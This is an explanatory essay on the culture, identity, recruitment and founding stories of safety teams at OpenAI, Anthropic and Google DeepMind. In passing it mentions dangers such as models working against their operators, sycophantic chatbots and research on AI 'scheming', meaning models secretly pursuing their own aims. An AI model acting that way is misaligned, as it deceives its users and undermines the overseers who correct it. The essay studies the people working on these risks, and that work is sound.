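# Organisational culture and identity of safety teams at frontier AI developers

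## What safety teams are, and what "culture" and "identity" mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. The usual examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three have safety teams, which are groups assigned to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. These dangers range from a model helping a scammer write letters to a model helping someone build a biological weapon or working against the people operating it.

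A safety team works for a company that earns its money from the models the team examines, and its members often have to make judgements that no rule settles. How they understand their purpose therefore matters a good deal. Researchers who study organisations describe this understanding using two concepts, culture and identity. Both terms need care because people use them loosely when discussing AI companies.

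### What the teams do

The work falls into four rough kinds, and one person may do several of them.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It produces papers, training methods and techniques for inspecting models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveyed 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 35% concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 19% red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and 18% alignment training. Nearly 94% rely on automated metrics, and about 1% study people. The survey covers the whole field, not just the companies, but its findings fit the picture of a safety researcher as someone who runs experiments on models.

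Safeguards teams protect released products by building filters that block dangerous requests and by watching for abuse. The label can also cover work on other problems. Anthropic's Safeguards Research team examined misalignment and chatbots that flatter their users, as well as misuse, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*.

Other staff test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. They check whether a model can help with a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. They then compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a published policy that says which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls this work "preparedness".

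Safety work also includes writing the safety report, or system card, that developers publish with each major model. David Robinson says in a resignation essay that he oversaw these reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. thezvi quotes the essay at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Anthropic's societal impacts team, which had nine members, fits none of these descriptions. It studies how AI changes society, and its head, Deep Ganguli, sees his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. beSpacific's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reproduces a passage from The Verge, which found no direct equivalent of the team at Anthropic's big competitors.

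### Who reports to whom

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by Wired. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff involved earlier in launch decisions, which would be a real gain. But the executive above the safety teams is now responsible for research as well, so she may have to settle disputes between the two.

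The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists, though they broadly agree on who does its work. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Its spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

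Jan Leike leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, guides the long-term research agenda. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy team, moved to Anthropic in January 2026 and reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve companies' frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail.

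The best public description of Google DeepMind's safety teams comes from its own researchers and dates from August 2024. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that one part of their team worked on alignment and another on "frontier safety", which included tests for dangerous capabilities. The team belonged to a larger safety and alignment organisation under Dragan. The company may well have changed this structure since.

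No primary source appears to give a current headcount for all safety staff at any of the three. Anthropic comes closest, with a figure for the whole company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that it had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares in the United States. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that, late in 2026, the company said it was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens already moved. A hundred people is about 2% of that workforce, but the size of the existing teams is unknown.

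### Culture: Schein's three levels

Whether people grouped together on an organisation chart form a team depends partly on organisational culture, the assumptions and habits that members share and teach to newcomers. Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT, gave the standard account of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). He divided it into three levels by how easily an outsider can see them.

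The most visible level of culture consists of what Schein called artifacts, such as offices, meetings, rituals and documents. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA* reports that members of the societal impacts team come to the office five days a week, spend much of the day in the eighth-floor cafeteria, train together at the gym and have met one another's mothers. Schein warned that artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The article presents the team's closeness as a reason members can disagree freely, but closeness could just as well make disagreeing painful, and descriptions of these practices can't show which is true.

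Stated values, the principles members profess, are the level below practices. "We are going to tell the truth," Ganguli said of his team. A stated value may or may not guide conduct, and it is most informative to look at moments when members must give something up to act on it.

The deepest level consists of underlying assumptions, beliefs so settled that members rarely voice them and find the alternatives strange. Schein thought groups acquire them when a way of working succeeds so often that nobody remembers having chosen it. OpenAI's "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps and correcting problems as they appear, looks like an example. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes an essay in which Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded that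 he regretted helping to spread the idea, because it had licensed sloppiness. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that it had been a massive success, and that if further scaling is too dangerous, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Such disputes are useful to an observer because people start defending an assumption only after some of them have stopped sharing it.

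A second, older candidate is the belief that AI is different, so nobody can treat it like previous technologies. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 opinion essay, put this belief at the core of safety thinking in the leading companies. Robinson remarked that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. People who assume AI is unlike anything before it may not think of hiring safety specialists from other industries. This is a guess, and his remark also fits a more ordinary explanation, that companies in a hurry hire the machine-learning people they already know.

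Two cautions apply. A company may have several cultures at once: thezvi, who talks to staff at several developers, finds a strong sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff and much less of it in other parts of the company. And a culture is not a device that managers can install. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that culture determines which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, as when a junior pilot feels able to overrule a senior one. Somebody still has to act. (The paper's subject is safety culture, the habits of a whole organisation towards danger, which is a narrower idea than Schein's.)

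### Identity: Albert and Whetten's three criteria

Organisational identity is the members' shared answer to the question "who are we?". Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the concept in a 1985 paper, *Organizational Identity*, and set three criteria for what belongs in the answer. A feature must be central, meaning that members regard it as essential to the organisation; distinctive, meaning that it sets the organisation apart from others it compares itself with; and enduring, meaning that members see it as persisting through change.

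An Anthropic employee might say, "we are the company that puts safety first". That claim is central if staff would feel the company had become something else without it. It is distinctive only by comparison with rivals, so it becomes less so if they come to look equally careful. Whether it endures depends on newcomers. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put the workforce at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. Nine months later it was 5,300, so at least 3,000 people, more than half the company, had been there for less than a year.

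Albert and Whetten also allowed for hybrid identities, in which an organisation combines two identities that do not normally go together. Their example was the university, which they saw as part church and part business. A frontier developer with a safety mission and a share offering is an obvious candidate. On their account, its staff will argue hardest when resources are tight or the organisation changes structure.

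The "enduring" criterion has drawn the most criticism. Dennis Gioia, Majken Schultz and Kevin Corley argued in 2000 that the label often lasts while its meaning changes. If they are right, two employees who joined five years apart can both believe in "safety first" and mean different things by it.

Culture and identity are distinct from mission statements, strategy, reputation and image. A mission statement is a text declaring an organisation's purpose, which members may believe, ignore or never have read. Strategy is a plan for reaching goals with limited means. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January was strategy, and an employee who heard the news and thought "of course, that's what we're like" was expressing identity. Reputation is what outsiders think of an organisation, while image, as organisation scholars often use the word, is what members believe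 outsiders think. The two can differ widely, especially where staff mostly talk to people who already agree with them.

### Four loyalties in one employee

Identification is how much a person defines themselves by belonging to a group. A safety researcher can identify with at least four groups: the team, the company, the research profession and the wider AI safety movement, which is a loose community of researchers, donors and writers who worry about catastrophic harm from AI.

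Suppose Ruth works at an AI developer, where she tests models for dangerous capabilities. A week before a launch, one test suggests the new model gives real help with a step in making a pathogen. She runs the test again and does not see the effect.

As a member of her team, Ruth wants to back the colleague who designed the test, but she also knows that after a false alarm, people won't listen to the team next time. As a loyal employee, she thinks the world is better off if her company stays ahead of less careful rivals, which is a reason to launch on schedule. Her friends in the movement, some of them at other companies, would want to know about the result today, whatever her contract says about confidentiality. As a scientist, she thinks one positive in two runs is not yet a finding, and she would like to run the test twenty more times and publish the method whatever the outcome.

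There is nothing wrong with any of these motives, and Ruth has all of them. With another month she could satisfy most of them, but the deadline forces her to choose. This is one reason the shorter release cycles in Chen's memo matter for how people on these teams see themselves.

Real people weight the four differently. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described Robinson as someone with no pre-formed opinions about existential risk who, as far as Achiam knew, did not belong to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the AI safety community grew. Robinson appealed to the standards of other safety professions. Leike and Vallone both left OpenAI and continued safety research at Anthropic, which suggests a stronger tie to the work than to the employer, though pay or a preferred manager could also explain the move. The AI safety movement is also partly divided from neighbouring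 fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, which is concerned more with injustice and present harms. They classed 95.4% as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields.

Much of what outsiders see as hypocrisy or betrayal in these companies is easier to understand as people identifying more strongly with one group than another. A researcher may stay quiet about a bad launch out of loyalty to the team, or resign publicly out of loyalty to the profession.

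### The state of the evidence

Almost all inside information about these teams comes from people with a stake in how the teams are seen. Company documents are the most plentiful source. They are good for facts such as headcount, particularly in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which matches the 5,300 figure. Company documents are much weaker evidence of conduct. Stelling and colleagues, whose 65 criteria include some on risk culture, warn that a company's commitments in a framework may not reflect what it does.

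Memoirs and resignation letters are first-hand accounts, but they come from people who had decided to leave, and they can be hard to interpret. When Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this as a sign that the company had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma's sentence covers himself, the organisation and society at large, and does not specify which decisions he had in mind.

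Press interviews reach people who have stayed at the companies, though often with the employer's consent. Journalists also form impressions across many conversations. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has documented AI researchers' beliefs, told Qureshi about one man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans do, but she did not think this view was common inside the companies. Her impression is useful, but it cannot replace a count of how many people there hold the view.

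There are few interview studies, and most cover topics other than the culture and identity of safety teams. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for example, uses interviews and a survey of safety and ethics experts to examine whether research on human beings suits their fields and what hinders it.

As of late 2026, no ethnography of a safety team inside a frontier developer appears to have been published. The closest work is a 2024 study of the surrounding community by Ahmed and colleagues. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the institutional divide between safety and ethics to anthropologists and sociologists willing to do the fieldwork. An ethnographer spending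 a year with a team could watch what its members do when a test result is ambiguous a week before launch. For now, outsiders have to infer a team's underlying assumptions from what current and former members choose to say.

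## How a sense of mission forms: recruitment, shared beliefs and daily practice

Many safety researchers have a sense of mission before they apply to a developer. They read a few books at university, argued about them with friends, and came to think that advanced AI could kill a great many people. The developer then has to identify the applicants who sincerely believe this, and keep them believing it while they work to ordinary deadlines.

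### Who applies

The best figures on recruitment come from a funder checking its own results. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large grant-maker with strong ties to effective altruism. One of its teams tries to draw people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by team member Asya, describes a 2023 survey in which the team asked 329 people to list, unprompted, the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early warnings about superintelligent AI were influential. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

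These numbers need some discounting. The team surveyed people who were doing work it considered valuable or seemed likely to do so, and it wanted to know whether its grants had worked. It was probably less likely to reach someone who took a machine-learning degree and answered a job advert. Respondents included employees of AI companies, but Asya gives no separate results for them.

Gabe's career, described in Asya's essay, shows how the steps connect. When he started at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He joined a group of seven to ten people who met each week in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He went to a long workshop in California, then to an interpretability bootcamp, and later ran Harvard's AI safety group. When he applied to AI companies, several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI. It is hard to tell how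 much these experiences changed him, because a first-year student who chose to discuss human extinction every week was already unusual.

Students were still taking this route in 2026. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, which included talk of careers. But fellowships have probably become more important relative to student clubs since the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists several, including MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Only 2% of the survey's respondents named MATS. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

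### The community behind the applicants

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024, is the main academic study of the community these recruits come from. It examines the community's "epistemic culture", or how it decides what it knows. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the work began in 2022 with a look at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. The team studied career advising and safety research, as well as the forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions mentioned earlier.

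Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. The groups were effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. The community sustained itself as forums and career advisers brought in newcomers, some of whom wrote research and forecasts that helped attract and persuade others. Ahmed told Overthink that people came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and read much the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's posts quickly, because the problem felt urgent. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the study also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

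The study is partly out of date, since the Future Fund no longer exists and the companies have grown enormously since 2022. Ahmed is also an unsympathetic observer, who called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and thinks institutions fell for hype. Her findings on how the beliefs spread can be right whether or not the beliefs are true. The study leaves open how much of this culture survives inside a company. A companion project, which Princeton CITP (the university's technology policy centre) announced alongside it, came closer to answering that by looking at the daily work of alignment researchers.

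### What a hiring interview can test

Anthropic puts every candidate through a "culture interview" with an employee, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies largely on anonymous sources. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Someone on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, wrote that they had admitted they would be unhappy if that happened to the stock, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Other applicants remembered a vaguer question about safety decisions that might cost revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. A former employee said the company suggests questions but does not fully script them.

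The share-price question seems to be fairly recent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the culture interview dates from the company's first day. But two former employees told Axios that it did not always include this question, and posts on Blind mention the question from 2025. Another source said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has wondered whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons, and the rising value of the shares gave him more reason to wonder.

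Interviewers may not learn much from the question. Anyone can say they would accept a loss, the expected answer is now public, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. The moral quandary is probably the better test, because an interviewer can keep asking for details. Even if candidates can easily fake an answer, the question may put off people who find this kind of talk tiresome, and those who join will have been warned that the company might one day make such a decision.

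### What newcomers hear at work

Once people have joined, they learn much of the culture from what leaders say and write. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Every two weeks he talks to staff for an hour about products, geopolitics and the AI industry, working from a document of three or four pages. The meeting is called "Dario Vision Quest", a name he at first resisted. He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and says he avoids "corpo speak".

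A newcomer who attends these meetings learns which considerations count as good reasons at Anthropic and the words used to express them. It is harder to know how freely staff argue back, because the description is Amodei's own. He gave it the same month Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. A frank explanation from the chief executive could have helped employees see how large that change was, or made it easier for them to accept.

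The best evidence on everyday talk inside several companies comes from interviews on a narrower subject, the automation of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

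Company and academic researchers differed most over an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that the company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders themselves brought up the dangers. Academics described nearly the opposite. One said that raising the subject could get you derided as a crackpot, and a professor said that people in academia who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

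Field and colleagues report several explanations for the divide. One is that people inside the companies have watched the models improve and remember the sceptical arguments that turned out wrong. Some participants also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they answer to investors.

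The study can't separate these explanations, and it gives no count of deep believers. Its participants were AI researchers in general, so it offers only indirect evidence about safety teams. Ten of the 25 came through referrals and contacts from MATS, which also paid for the research. MATS gets money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Transformer. Much of what outsiders can learn about this community therefore comes from people whose work depends, directly or indirectly, on a single grant-maker. Their findings are less independent of one another than they look, though that doesn't make them wrong, and some are unflattering.

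If selection explains most of the divide, meetings and memos mainly maintain beliefs that staff already held when they joined. That was probably true of Anthropic when it was small. It is less likely at a company where more than half the staff arrived within nine months, because only a limited number of deep believers are available to hire.

Shared vocabulary helps newcomers fit in. Field and colleagues found that participants used terms such as "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, and that all but two were comfortable discussing the possibility that automated research might lead to an intelligence explosion. For his own planning, one company researcher used a chart by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. If the trend holds, he said, "you can put it on a calendar".

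People in the field also share estimates of "p(doom)", a half-joking name for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. These estimates are poor measurements because one person's 10% may refer to extinction within a decade and another's to any disaster this century. But asking a new colleague for their number presumes that it isn't zero, and people who state a figure in front of others may later feel bound to defend it. Most of the evidence comes from forums and public interviews, so it is unclear how common the practice is inside safety teams.

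### Publication and peers

Friends in the field reinforce what a researcher hears from the company's leaders. Transformer suggests that almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier developer. A researcher who publishes a good experiment earns the respect of these people as well as their manager's, which helps explain why some safety staff feel more loyal to the field than to their employer.

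Researchers post much of this work as preprints or on LessWrong, a forum popular in the community, without publishing it in a journal. A more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Researchers publish this way partly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, has collected other reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding mainstream venues, including that everybody they want to talk to already works with them. This is efficient, but it means the people who judge a piece of work mostly share its author's assumptions.

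Employers also influence what these peers get to read. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said that most of their comments were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, a safety researcher can win recognition more easily by solving a problem than by exposing one at the company.

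### How far the whole company shares the mission

Among the frontier developers, Anthropic tries hardest to make safety part of everyone's identity. All candidates, including salespeople, have a culture interview, and the careers page says "the mission is what we're all here for". Amodei, the chief executive, told an interviewer that the company had done extraordinarily well at "making everyone feel the mission". But thezvi's informal impression is that staff outside the technical teams feel much less responsibility, and he has less reason than Amodei to judge the company favourably.

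OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. That goal requires both safety and getting the technology to people, so an employee who has spent the year adding features to ChatGPT can reasonably see that work as the mission. Interconnects likened OpenAI's culture in 2024 to Twitter's, and considered Anthropic's much more sensitive to safety. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side, and doubted that this would be as easy now. Safety therefore seems to define particular teams at OpenAI more than the company as a whole.

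The same is probably true of Google DeepMind. In 2024 its researchers described safety as the work of one organisation within the company, and the parent company had a large business and a settled culture long before it had a frontier model. Interconnects described Google's approach to releasing technology as largely constant. This is weak evidence, and a safety team in such a company could be just as committed as one at Anthropic but have less effect on how its colleagues see themselves.

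There is even less evidence about the other developers. Field and colleagues contrast Meta's culture of releasing models openly with OpenAI's more closed approach, which suggests that in 2025 openness was a more distinctive part of Meta's identity than safety was. xAI's stated purpose is to understand the universe, and detailed first-hand accounts of its safety staff are scarce. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that AI companies in China are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money, but he was generalising about the industry from outside it, so his remark doesn't establish what safety staff at DeepSeek or Zhipu believe. Zhipu signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in Seoul in May 2024, so the commitments don't show how the six companies' cultures differ.

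### Does a mission make people more careful?

Someone who believes that a model could help to kill thousands of people will presumably look harder for flaws in it and be more willing to annoy a manager by raising them. The evidence for extra effort is fairly good. Ahmed noticed how much unpaid work went into the field, and Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to work on AI safety. But this is evidence of hard work on research, and it doesn't show that people take more care over a product launch.

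Willingness to object is harder to trace to a sense of mission. Jan Leike, who plainly has one, left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders. But David Robinson, who had no known ties to effective altruism, also left and criticised the company publicly. People are evidently willing to object even if they didn't enter the field through the student groups and forums.

Axios describes two cases in which Anthropic appeared to put its mission ahead of money. It refused to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, and lost government contracts. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, because of safety concerns. Both decisions fit the claim that mission produces care, but they are weak evidence for it because outsiders don't know whether they left the company worse off overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached first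 place in the US app charts.

One argument against a strong shared mission is that it can create blind spots. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in a paper quoted by Transformer, compared research on "scheming" (AI models secretly pursuing their own aims) with attempts fifty years earlier to teach apes language. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously, and they worried that a small, close-knit group that already expected dangerous AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Some people in the field have similar worries. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The mistakes they saw in their own community included insularity and a lack of independent thought. The sample was small and may not have been representative, but the interviewees had little reason to disparage their own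 field.

A shared mission can also narrow the choice of research topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer what a model computes) "misguided". He blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of sympathetic grant-makers. Researchers in older language-processing fields also complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known methods. Research priorities can shift, though, and Transformer reports that Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

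A sense of mission can bias how a tester interprets a result, in either direction. Ruth, the tester from the earlier example, had a new model that seemed to help with making a pathogen in one run and not in the next. The first run will look like the real result if she came to the job expecting dangerous models, and the second will if she believes that the world is safer when her company leads. Sincerity would not help her choose between the runs, because she could be sincere in either case.

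Trust is the other problem. Amodei told the same interviewer that everyone at Anthropic has faith that "everyone else there is working for the right reason". People who trust each other can admit mistakes and speak plainly, but trust also makes checking feel unnecessary, or even rude. The researcher who was impressed to hear leaders discuss the dangers openly may have been right to be reassured, but leaders who describe a danger well can still handle it badly.

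The evidence for blind spots suggests that commitment predicts how hard people will look for danger in a model better than it predicts whether they will notice their own mistakes. This evidence concerns research more than launches, so it does not show that committed teams release models that are less safe. Still, a team with a strong mission may need more outside checking than an indifferent one, because its members are slower to suspect each other. In Ruth's case, someone who has never met the colleague who designed the test would give a second opinion on it.

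## Founding stories and how they are used

New staff at an AI developer soon hear why the company exists, usually through a story about its founders and what they feared. A founding story is an account of an organisation's origins that members repeat and use to judge its conduct. They may keep using it long after parts of it are no longer true.

### Sagas and the uniqueness paradox

The American sociologist Burton Clark gave the classic account of such stories after studying three liberal arts colleges, Antioch, Reed and Swarthmore. In *The Distinctive College* (1970), he reconstructed each college's history and compared the three to see how an unusual idea took hold and lasted. In a 1972 article, he developed the concept he had drawn from them, the "organizational saga". An organizational saga is a group's shared belief, rooted in its history and held with strong feeling, that it has accomplished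 something unique.

The three sagas began in different conditions. Reed was a new college, so its first president could shape everything. Antioch was close to collapse when a reformer took over and had students alternate between classes and jobs. Swarthmore was healthy but open to change. A determined president started each saga, but it outlived him only because senior professors adopted it, the teaching reflected it, and students and alumni came to care about it. Clark thought that believing such a story made people loyal, so they would put up with a good deal before leaving. He also saw that believers could start to divide the world into their own lucky few and everyone else.

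In 1983 Joanne Martin and three co-authors compared the stories that employees tell in a wide range of organisations. They identified seven that kept turning up in almost the same form, even though employees told them to show what made their own company different. In one of the seven, a senior person breaks a rule and a junior employee objects. At IBM, a young security guard refused to let the chairman into a restricted area because he had the wrong badge, and the chairman waited while someone fetched the right one. At Revlon, a receptionist told the company's founder that he couldn't take away the sign-in sheet, and he fired her. Martin and her colleagues suggested that the seven stories had spread because they deal with worries people have in any workplace, such as whether they might lose their job.

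AI developers, which Martin's team didn't study, also seem to have a recurring story. In it, a powerful technology is coming, the people most likely to build it can't be trusted with it, and so a more careful group has to build it first. OpenAI's founders told this story with Google as the untrusted developer, and many people tell it with Anthropic's founders as the careful group and OpenAI as the untrusted developer. The repetition should make an employee less confident that the story sets the company apart, though it doesn't make any version false.

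### DeepMind and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Four years later Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders competed to buy it. Google bought it for $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. He kept the company in London.

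The part of the story that matters most to safety staff is Google's reported promise of a neutral ethics and safety board as part of its offer for DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, believed that the offer wasn't the best financially. He said in an article carried by the Oxford Martin School that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise, but added that he hadn't known the details of the negotiations. Neither company appears to have published the contract, so outsiders can't check what Google agreed to.

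The board's fate is also unclear. The Verge noted that its scope and membership had always been uncertain, and cited a 2019 report in The Economist that it owned any human-level AI DeepMind might create. The Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson later reported that a different body, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. If both reports are right, an ordinary internal committee replaced a board with remarkable legal power. But the original board may never have had that power.

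Credit for the promise depends partly on who tells the story. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Yet in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, the reviewer came away thinking that Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for the board. Suleyman has since left, so if the reviewer is right, DeepMind's staff have inherited a safety promise without its strongest advocate.

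### OpenAI's announcement and its Charter

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 was more high-minded. It described a non-profit research company with no need to generate a financial return, whose researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors had committed $1 billion.

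OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. In the one now on OpenAI's website, the founders hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase ends "as is possible safely" in the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, published on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. OpenAI may have cut "safely" later, or the institute may have received a different draft.

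OpenAI's mission changed within a few years. When OpenAI had 60 staff, it described its mission as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and spreading the benefits widely. In its 2018 Charter, it redefined the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this, so OpenAI could succeed without building AGI.

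The Charter's best-known promise, which follows from the same idea, is that OpenAI would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and would start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

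OpenAI didn't name anyone to decide whether a rival was value-aligned or to estimate its chances of success, so managers who wanted to keep racing could conclude that nobody else was careful enough. OpenAI also gave a reason to race in the Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The company nonetheless presented the promise as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the clause alongside the company's cap on investors' returns as evidence that its incentives pointed towards a good outcome. Three years later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five new principles and left the clause out. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commits the company to cooperate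 but, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, not to step aside. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why the principles change, but he didn't explain this omission. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so employees could quote either document.

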